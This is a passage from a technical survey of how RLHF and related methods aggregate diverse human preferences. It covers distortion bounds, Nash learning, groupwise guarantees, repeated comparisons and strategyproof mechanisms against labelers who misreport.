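which is close to η/2 when η is large. Their proof extends the 50% example by adding many rivals, all worth the same to any given labeler. Every pair of responses is then tied, so the data contain no clue about which response is y. With 100 responses, any method gives y at most 1% of the time in some arrangement, for a distortion of 3.7. With more responses, and with weaker preferences for the rivals balanced by a smaller group that favours y, the ratio approaches D(10), or 5.

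The ratio of average rewards can be high even when the loss is small. If the majority values the rivals at 0.01 instead of 0.2, every pair stays tied when only 4.8% of labelers favour y. The average rewards are then 0.048 and 0.0095, a ratio of 5.0 but a difference of 0.04, compared with 0.32 in the original example.

Without a KL penalty, RLHF always gives the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion in this case is at most D(η)² and at least of order η. The table gives the values from their formulas.

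| Choice sharpness η | Best possible guarantee with one comparison per labeler | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

Oko and colleagues have since revisited RLHF's distortion.

If labelers would choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of comparisons, then η = 4.6 and the best possible guarantee is 2.3. Randomness in the labelers' choices helps here, as it does with a single labeler. When labelers never err, the distortion of any method grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses, and Borda's distortion is infinite. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the bounds do not depend on the number of responses, which matters for text because the number of possible responses is vast.

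### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback attains the bound D(η). It uses no reward model, and instead looks for the policy with the best worst-case chance of winning a comparison:

maximise over π: the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

Here P(π beats π′) is the probability that a random labeler prefers a response from π to one from π′. A policy ties with a copy of itself, so the minimum over π′ can't exceed 50%. Game theory guarantees that some policy reaches 50%, which means no other policy beats it more than half the time. Wu and colleagues used the same target for preferences that do not come from a reward.

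For one prompt and no KL penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that dates from the 1960s. If one response beats every other response by majority, the lottery always picks it. In the cycle where two-thirds of labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it picks each response a third of the time. In the earlier 60–40 example, where including C led RLHF to pick B, the lottery picks A whether or not C is on the list. The lottery depends on each pair's win rate but not on how often the pair appears in the data. Halpern and colleagues note that adding exact copies of a response does not affect the lottery, although adding near-copies can.

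A developer can compute the lottery by linear programming when the list of responses is short. For a language model, developers approximate it through self-play, training the policy against responses from its own successive versions.

The proof that Nash learning attains D(η) rests on one inequality. Write g(t) = σ(ηt) − 1/2 for the amount by which a reward difference of t raises the win probability above 50%, and s = g(1). For any rewards u and v between 0 and 1,

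g(u − v) ≤ (η/4) · u − s · v.

To see why, note that for t between 0 and 1 the curve g lies below its tangent at 0, which is (η/4)t, and above the straight line st, which meets it at 0 and 1. There are two cases:

- If u ≥ v, then g(u − v) ≤ (η/4)(u − v). Since s is at most η/4, replacing (η/4)v by sv can only raise the right side.
- If u < v, then g(u − v) = −g(v − u) ≤ −s(v − u) = su − sv, and replacing su by (η/4)u can only raise it.

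Now let u be a labeler's reward for a response from the Nash policy and v the same labeler's reward for a response from the best policy. The best policy does not beat the Nash policy, so g(u − v) is at least 0 on average. Averaging the inequality over labelers and responses gives

0 ≤ (η/4) · W_Nash − s · W_best,

where W is average reward. The distortion W_best / W_Nash is therefore at most η/(4s), which equals D(η). RLHF compares the two responses only through their records against other responses, so its proof has to use the inequality twice, and the factor appears squared.

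Nash learning doesn't recover the missing information. With only two responses, Nash learning, like RLHF, picks the one most labelers prefer, so y loses if only 40% favour it. Its worst case is better than RLHF's, but it needs reliable win rates for every pair of responses. With 100 equally common responses, each pair makes up only about one in 5,000 comparisons. The analysis also doesn't cover generalisation from one prompt to another.

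### Staying close to the reference policy

RLHF can do far worse when the policy has to stay close to the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues limit the KL divergence instead of penalising it, and compare each method with the best policy within the limit. They show that a policy that is optimal under a penalty is also optimal under a limit equal to its own divergence, so the two formulations are equivalent.

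The following example uses their construction with η = 10.

| Response | Reward for 99.95% of labelers | Reward for the other 0.05% | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.9995 |

Suppose labelers compare a and b almost exclusively with c. Both nearly always lose, but b wins 0.055% of the time and a only 0.037%. The few labelers who like b almost always choose it over c, while the majority, who mildly like a, almost never choose it over c because c is much better. RLHF therefore gives b a higher reward than a, even though a would beat b in 73% of direct comparisons.

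Without a KL limit this mistake would do no harm, because RLHF would pick c. But suppose the reference policy produces a and b about equally often and almost never produces c. A KL limit of 0.7 then allows any mix of a and b but keeps c rare. RLHF picks b, whose average reward is 1/200 of a's. Nash learning compares a policy only with others within the limit, so it picks a. In constructions like this, the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with η, while that of Nash learning stays within D(η) for every reference policy and every limit.

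The example requires c to appear about 2,700 times as often as a or b in the comparisons, but almost never in the reference policy's output. This can't happen if the compared responses are sampled from the reference policy, which most of the coverage theorems assume. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be in that case.

The choice of pairs matters too. The upper bound on RLHF's distortion assumes that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. Gölz and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the distortion can be arbitrarily large at any η. This can happen when labelers mostly compare neighbours in a long chain of responses. Each pair of neighbours can be nearly tied even as average reward falls from one to the next, and the ratios between their average rewards multiply along the chain. The result is also relevant to public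 leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits a single Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

### A guarantee for every group at once

A policy with high average welfare can still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider a chatbot that knows which groups a user belongs to, for example from account settings, and can respond differently to different users. They compare its policy on each group with the best single distribution of responses for that group.

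If the groups do not overlap, the developer can run Nash learning separately on each. But a user may be young, a parent and a coffee expert, and can receive only one policy. Treating every combination as its own group would split the data among up to a million combinations for 20 groups. The method of Brodkey and colleagues, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), instead keeps one distribution of responses and one weight for each group, and repeats these steps:

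1. Mix the distributions of the current user's groups according to their weights.
2. Draw one response from the mixture and another at random, and ask the user which is better.
3. Shift the distributions of the user's groups towards the winner, within the KL limit.
4. Raise the weights of those whose distribution did better in the comparison than the mixture did, and lower those that did worse.

The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds. With high probability, no distribution of responses beats it by more than a small margin in any group. The proof for Nash learning relies on this property, so averaging the same inequality over a group's members bounds that group's distortion. As data accumulate, the bound for every group approaches D(η), which is about 1.08 at η = 1 and 2.53 at η = 5. No method can guarantee lower distortion in general, because group membership may be unrelated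 to what people want.

When members of a group want similar things, the guarantee is much stronger. Suppose η = 5, the best single distribution gives a group an average reward of 0.80, and giving each member their favourite response would raise this to 0.85. Brodkey and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the learned policy's average reward is at most (D(5) − 1) · 0.05, or 0.08, below that of the best single distribution, so the group's distortion is at most 1.11. If all members share a favourite that the KL limit allows, the bound on distortion is 1.

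The method was tested on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The ratings served as the true rewards, and the learner received one simulated comparison per person in the training data. Characteristics such as age, coffee expertise and working from home defined six overlapping groups. The table shows the distortion of the worst-served group, averaged over many runs.

| Method | Worst-group distortion |
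|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 |
| No training, all four coffees equally often | 1.12 |

Most of GLHF's advantage over Nash learning comes from avoiding harm to minorities. The two methods that ignored groups raised average welfare but left some groups worse off than no training did. GLHF improved only slightly on no training. The gains were larger in a second test, which used synthetic ratings of six answers to a question. GLHF scored 1.07, Nash learning 1.36 and no training 1.74, where lower is better.

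The coffee result does not test the theorem. The simulated labelers always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite η and therefore an infinite bound. At η = 4 the figures were similar (1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning), but there was too little data for the guarantee to be informative. With about 3,000 comparisons and δ = 5%, the theorem's margin of error is 0.85 even for the whole population, and the largest possible margin is 1. Brodkey and colleagues also chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data.

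### Asking the same labeler again

More information about each labeler can reduce the unavoidable distortion, but only if the method uses the record of which labels came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues prove that, even with several comparisons per labeler, the lower bound D(η) still holds for any method that rarely picks a response that loses to every other response by majority vote. This includes both RLHF and Nash learning.

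In the 50% example, suppose each labeler compares y with its rival twice and answers independently each time. The two answers would agree half the time if everyone were indifferent, but they agree 88% of the time in the divided population. Two answers therefore show that labelers disagree, but not which side feels more strongly. In a mirrored population, where 43.2% of labelers prefer the rival by 1 and the rest prefer y by 0.2, every pattern of two answers is just as common, but y is worse by 0.32 on average. A third answer distinguishes the two populations, because y wins all three comparisons for 43% of labelers and the rival wins all three for 39% in the original population, and these figures are swapped in the mirrored one.

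Three answers per labeler are not always enough to rank responses by average reward. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that if labelers can disagree in any way, this ranking takes on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats of the same pair per labeler, where Δ is the smallest difference in average reward. Let p be a labeler's probability of choosing y. The probability of any pattern of k answers is a polynomial in p of degree k, so k repeats reveal only the averages of p, p², …, p^k across labelers. The reward difference is log(p/(1 − p))/η, which is not a polynomial, so two populations can have the same k averages but average reward differences of opposite sign.

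Aiyer and Shao also show that this many repeats suffice, using the series

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σₖ (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k.

Since p^k is the probability that y wins the first k comparisons, a learner can estimate the sum by asking a labeler about the same pair until the answer changes. If y wins the first s comparisons and then loses, the learner scores the pair at (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/s)/η in favour of y. On average, this score equals the labeler's true reward difference. Limiting the number of repeats introduces a bias that shrinks exponentially as the limit increases.

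How fast the bias shrinks with more repeats depends heavily on η. For a difference of 0.1 in average reward, Aiyer and Shao's bound on the bias requires 12 repeats at η = 1 and about 380 at η = 5. At η = 5, a labeler with a reward difference of 1 gives the same answer about 148 times in a row on average. Aiyer and Shao reduce the number of comparisons by choosing the number of repeats at random and giving more weight to the terms that need long runs. In their synthetic experiments, this method averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per labeler and task.

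This result requires a labeler's repeated answers to be independent, but a labeler who remembers the first answer may give it again, and then repeats add no information. Volunteers also rarely give many labels. In January 2024, Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The method also assumes that all labelers have the same known η. Repeats measure how consistently someone chooses, so if η varies, a careful labeler with mild preferences looks like someone with strong ones.

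### Different questions and choices among three

Comparisons of different pairs can reveal more when rewards have a simple structure. Halpern and colleagues describe two results for linear rewards, one for noise-free choices and one for Bradley–Terry choices. The second comes from *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026). In both settings, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per labeler are enough to determine how common each type of labeler is. A labeler's two answers depend on the same few weights, so each helps to interpret the other.

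Given the distribution of types, the learner can maximise any welfare function, including those that favour equal outcomes. For example, suppose one response is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the labelers and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the product of rewards is higher for the first. With one comparison per labeler, each response wins half the time, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. *DPO with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025), a preprint of the paper by Chidambaram and colleagues, also proposes finding the types by expectation–maximisation, much as MaxMin-RLHF does.

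Shirali and colleagues require less structure, though they also recover less information. They show that no standard estimator can estimate the variance of reward differences across labelers from anonymous labels, but that pairs of labels from the same person are enough. A developer can use this variance to approximately correct DPO. The correction cannot always find the better response, because the 50% example and its mirror image have the same variance but opposite averages.

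Choices among three responses can reveal correlations between rewards that pairwise comparisons miss. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that rewards vary across labelers according to a joint normal distribution and that each labeler picks the response with the highest reward. Suppose three responses have the same average reward and equally variable rewards. Labelers then split evenly on every pair, whatever the correlations. If the rewards are independent, each response wins a third of the three-way choices. But if two responses are near-duplicates that the same people like, the remaining response wins about half.

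Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that pairwise win rates never determine the correlations in this model, while the win rates in all three-way choices determine both the averages and the correlations, up to a common shift and scale. For average welfare, three-way choices add information about the size of reward differences. Pairwise win rates already show which of two responses has the higher average, because a normal distribution is symmetric, but they cannot distinguish a large average difference from a small one that hardly varies between labelers. A policy trained with a KL penalty depends on these sizes. The result assumes a normal distribution, which rules out the lopsided preferences in the 50% example.

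Developers may also be able to learn, without asking more questions, how strongly a labeler prefers one response to another. Halpern and colleagues point to work on how long labelers take to choose, which can carry information about this.

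## Labelers who misreport to steer the result

The methods so far allow for honest errors but not for deliberate misreporting. A labeler who knows that the labels will shape the policy may get a policy they like better by misreporting.

A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by lying, whatever data the others supply. A labeler gains if the learned policy has a higher expected reward, under that labeler's true reward function, than it would if the labels followed that function. A method is ε-strategyproof if lying gains a labeler at most ε. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these definitions to a fixed set of pairs. To lie, a labeler picks a false reward function and answers every comparison as a Bradley–Terry labeler with that function would.

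### How exaggeration pays

Suppose the developer learns each labeler's reward accurately and chooses the response with the highest average reward. The numbers come from an example by Kleine Buening and colleagues.

| Response | Labeler 1 | Labeler 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |

If both labelers are honest, the developer chooses a. Labeler 1 prefers b by 0.25, so it picks b in 56% of comparisons. If labeler 1 instead picks b 68% of the time, the estimated difference rises to 0.75, which outweighs labeler 2's preference of 0.5 for a, and the developer chooses b. Labeler 1's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the average reward falls to 0.375.

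Maximising the minimum doesn't solve the problem, because a labeler can pretend to be the worst off. Suppose labeler 2 values a at 0.5 and b at 0.375, and the max–min choice is a. Labeler 1 can give b the higher minimum by claiming that a is worth 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues use such examples to show that neither Zhong and colleagues' average-welfare method nor MaxMin-RLHF is strategyproof.

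A single liar can destroy almost all of the achievable welfare. Suppose ten labelers value a at 0.1 and b at 0, while an eleventh values a at 0 and b at 0.001. If the eleventh claims to value b at slightly more than 1, b wins and the average reward falls from 0.09 to 0.0001. Kleine Buening and colleagues put the worst-case loss at about BL, where B limits the length of the weights and L the length of the features, but they calculate this from the sum of the labelers' rewards, although they define welfare as the average. When the developer maximises the average reward of M labelers, one labeler's profitable lie can lower that average by at most 2BL/M. A single liar therefore does serious damage only if there are few labelers or the others have weak preferences.

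### Why strategyproof methods can do badly

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that for every strategyproof method, there is a problem on which its gap is at least (M − 1)/M and its average reward is at most about 1/M of the best achievable. More data or better coverage does not help.

The proof relies on a theorem about voting from the 1970s by Gibbard and Satterthwaite. If a deterministic voting rule can produce at least three outcomes and voters may rank them in any order, then either some voter can gain by lying or one voter dictates the result. To apply it, Kleine Buening and colleagues take a single prompt and give each response its own feature, so that labelers can have any ranking. Each labeler values their favourite response at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0. On such problems a strategyproof RLHF method is also a strategyproof voting rule, which leaves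 two possibilities:

- **One labeler dictates.** The dictator's favourite may be everyone else's last choice, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. With five labelers, the method then earns an average of 0.2 when almost 1 was available.
- **Only two responses can ever win.** If all labelers agree that both are poor, the method earns almost 0.

For policies that choose at random, the proof cites a later theorem by Gibbard. Kleine Buening and colleagues summarise it as allowing only mixtures of dictatorships and rules with two possible outcomes. In their example, each labeler has a different favourite but all share the same second choice. A randomly drawn dictator never picks that second choice, so the average reward is about 1/M.

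That summary leaves out some strategyproof rules. A developer could draw a labeler at random, ask for their two favourite responses and toss a coin to choose between them. Labelers do best by answering honestly under this rule, and in the example it chooses the compromise half the time. The 1/M limit applies again if each labeler has two private favourites above the compromise, so the theorem may still be true, but the published proof does not cover every random policy.

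The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem describes the worst case, and it assumes that labelers can have any ranking and that nobody pays or charges them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that the theorem also does not show how hard it is to find a lie that helps the labeler. Finding one is easy when rewards are averaged and there are only two responses, because exaggerating can never hurt the labeler.

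### A median in place of an average

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming that the policy can set the average value of each feature independently of the others, anywhere within a fixed range such as −1 to 1. The voting problems in the proof violate this assumption, because giving one response more often means giving others less often.

Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps:

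1. Compute the MLE of each labeler's weights from that labeler's own comparisons.
2. Form a confidence set around each estimate.
3. Pick one weight vector from each set and take the median of each weight separately. All possible picks together give a set of plausible medians.
4. Value each policy by the lowest reward that any plausible median gives it.
5. Choose the policy with the highest such value.

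A median resists exaggeration. Suppose the developer knows the weights exactly and five labelers give a feature weights of −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 3. The average is 0.3 and the median is 0.5. If the first labeler reports −20 instead, the average drops to −3.3 but the median stays at 0.5. The first labeler can move the median only by reporting a number above 0.5, which would raise it, and a labeler who dislikes the feature wants it lower.

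When the policy can set each feature independently, it sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative. The method then amounts to a majority vote on each feature, regardless of how strong the preferences are.

Without the independence assumption, labelers can manipulate the median too. Suppose three labelers with weights (3, 1), (0, 0.2) and (1, 2) choose between a response with features (0.5, 0.5) and one with features (0.75, 0). The median weights are (1, 1), so the first response wins by 1 to 0.75. The first labeler prefers the second response, by 2.25 to 2, and can make it win by reporting (3, 0), which lowers the second median to 0.2 and the first response's score to 0.6. Such trade-offs between features are common in real responses, since a text can rarely become more detailed without becoming longer.

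### Why a small incentive to lie remains

When weights are estimated, a labeler can gain by exaggerating even if the features are independent. Suppose three labelers have weights of −1, 0.05 and 0.2 on one feature, and each estimate is correct but has a margin of error of 0.1. The median could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.15. Since its sign is uncertain, the pessimistic policy sets the feature to 0. If the middle labeler claims a weight of 1, the plausible medians run from 0.1 to 0.3, and the policy sets the feature to 1. The labeler gains 0.05. Exaggerating in this way works only for weights that are small compared with the margin of error, so the gain is small too.

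In this example, such exaggeration increases the gap in average reward, which Kleine Buening and colleagues argue cannot happen. The average reward falls from 0 to −0.25 because the labeler with weight −1 loses much more than the other two gain.

Their theorem limits labeler i's gain from lying, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

C · κᵢ · √((d + log(M/δ)) / n).

Here n is the number of comparisons per labeler, and κᵢ is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in labeler i's data. The constant C includes the exponential factor 1/γ.

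Pessimism normally needs the data to cover only the best policy. The proof of this theorem, however, compares the learned policy with the one the method would produce given labeler i's exact weights. That policy depends on the other labelers' data, which may be lies, so it could be almost any policy. Labeler i cannot change κᵢ, because it depends on the compared pairs and not on the labels. If we require only that no labeler gains by lying while the others are honest, the data need to cover only the policy learned from honest labels.

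Covering every policy gets harder as the number of features, d, grows. With one prompt and features that range from −1 to 1, κᵢ is at least √d/2 no matter which pairs the developer chooses. This lower bound is 1.6 for ten features and 32 for 4,096.

### When more labelers weaken the guarantee

If all labelers are honest, Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the gap in average reward by a quantity of order

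√(d/M) + κM√(d/n),

leaving out logarithms. Now κ is the largest coverage coefficient of the best policy in any labeler's data. The √(d/M) term is the price of using a median instead of an average, and the other term comes from estimation error. With κ = 1, d = 10, n = 100,000 and all constants set to 1, the bound is smallest at about 29 labelers.

| Labelers | √(d/M) | κM√(d/n) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
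| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 29 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 10.10 |

Here n is the number of comparisons per labeler, so 29 labelers supply 2.9 million in total. The best number of labelers is (n/(4κ²))^(1/3). At that number, the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/6), so halving it requires 64 times as many comparisons from each labeler.

Adding labelers beyond this point weakens the guarantee but doesn't necessarily make the policy worse. The factor M arises because the proof replaces the true weights with estimates one labeler at a time and adds up the changes. A median can't move by more than the largest individual error, so a sharper argument could avoid this factor. That argument would need good coverage of each feature separately.

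The √(d/M) term has a more serious problem. The proof treats labelers' weights as independent draws from one distribution and relies on the claim that their median approaches their average as M grows. That holds for symmetric distributions but not for lopsided ones. If 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1, the median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34. The method then sets the feature to 1 when −1 would be best, which leaves a gap of 0.68 however many labelers take part. The median method therefore fails on the same lopsided populations as pooled comparisons.

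### Charging labelers for their influence

The impossibility result does not apply if the developer can charge labelers. Park and colleagues study labelers who state a probability for each answer instead of picking one.

The paper's example of a lie uses a rule that takes the lowest probability any labeler gives each answer and rescales these minimums to sum to 1. One labeler truly believes the probabilities for two answers are 60% and 40%, and all the others give them 20% and 80%. If everyone reports truthfully, the minimums are 20% and 40%, so the combined opinion is 33% and 67%. If the first labeler reports 87% and 13% instead, the combined opinion becomes 60% and 40%, exactly that labeler's true view.

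To prevent this, Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory:

1. Choose the combined opinion p that minimises the total distance Σ d(Pᵢ, p) to the reported opinions Pᵢ.
2. Charge each labeler for the harm done to the others. The charge is the others' total distance from p, minus the smallest total distance they could have had if the developer had ignored this labeler.

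A labeler wants to minimise the sum of the charge and the distance between p and their true opinion. Apart from a constant that the labeler can't influence, this sum equals the group's total distance, calculated with the labeler's true opinion instead of the reported one. The developer minimises exactly this total when the labeler is honest, so misreporting can't make the sum smaller.

Suppose two labelers assign an answer a probability of 20% and a third assigns it 60%, and distance is the KL divergence from each opinion to the combined one. The combined opinion is then the average, 33%. If the third labeler reports honestly, their distance from the average is 0.148 and their payment is 0.087, for a total loss of 0.236. Reporting 100% would move the average to 47% and cut the distance to 0.036, but it would raise the payment to 0.310 and the total loss to 0.346.

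Each labeler does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. By choosing a suitable distance, the developer can justify any rule in a family that runs from the minimum to the average and beyond. But the mechanism assumes that labelers trade distance against money at a known rate. It also assumes that they care about the combined opinion on each question, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues let them care about the final policy. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as taxes, or a company could deduct them from pay. Paying labelers a fixed fee for taking part would not change their incentives, so they could still earn money overall.

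Charges are unnecessary if someone can check the answers later. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers reports on matters such as traffic, which road sensors confirm after a delay. Its method gives more weight to workers whose reports turn out to be accurate. The paper proves that honesty is optimal and that regret grows like √T. A median would have regret proportional to T, because it never gives the most accurate worker more weight. This approach does not settle disagreements about what a good response is, because no sensor can check a value judgement.

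### When choices contain no noise

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF, which pools all labels, becomes strategyproof in the limit where labelers choose according to their reported preferences without random errors. This follows from the equivalence described earlier, under which pooling gives each labeler the same expected benefit as letting a randomly drawn labeler decide.

Without noise, a labeler can only vote for one response or the other, so they cannot exaggerate the strength of their preference. The honest vote is best for them whenever their vote affects the result.

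When honest labels carry Bradley–Terry noise, a labeler can exaggerate by choosing the preferred response more often than an honest labeler would, and this always moves the result in the labeler's favor. Suppose 40 labelers each supply an equal share of the labels, all pairs are alike, and one labeler prefers y to its rival by 1. An honest Bradley–Terry labeler picks y 73% of the time. Always picking it raises the model's probability of choosing y by 0.27/40, or 0.7 percentage points. At a choice sharpness of 5, the increase is only 0.02 points. Labelers may exaggerate in this way without meaning to mislead anyone, because all they do is choose the response they prefer every time.

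The noise-free result is consistent with the impossibility result, which allows strategyproof methods but shows that they do badly on some problems. Following a random labeler is one such method, and when labelers have different favourites but share a second choice, it achieves an average of about 1/M, as the theorem predicts. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare as the improvement over a coin toss, and prove that following a random labeler can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. This happens when a small group has a strong preference and almost everyone else has a weak opposing one. The pattern did not arise in their four datasets, on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot responses, where the loss was limited.

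The result also depends on the model choosing responses with its fitted probabilities. If the policy always gives the highest-scoring response, noise-free labelers can change which one it gives by misreporting their rankings, because this changes the Borda scores. Suppose three labelers rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. B has the highest Borda score. If one of the first three claims to rank B last, A and B tie. If two do, A wins.
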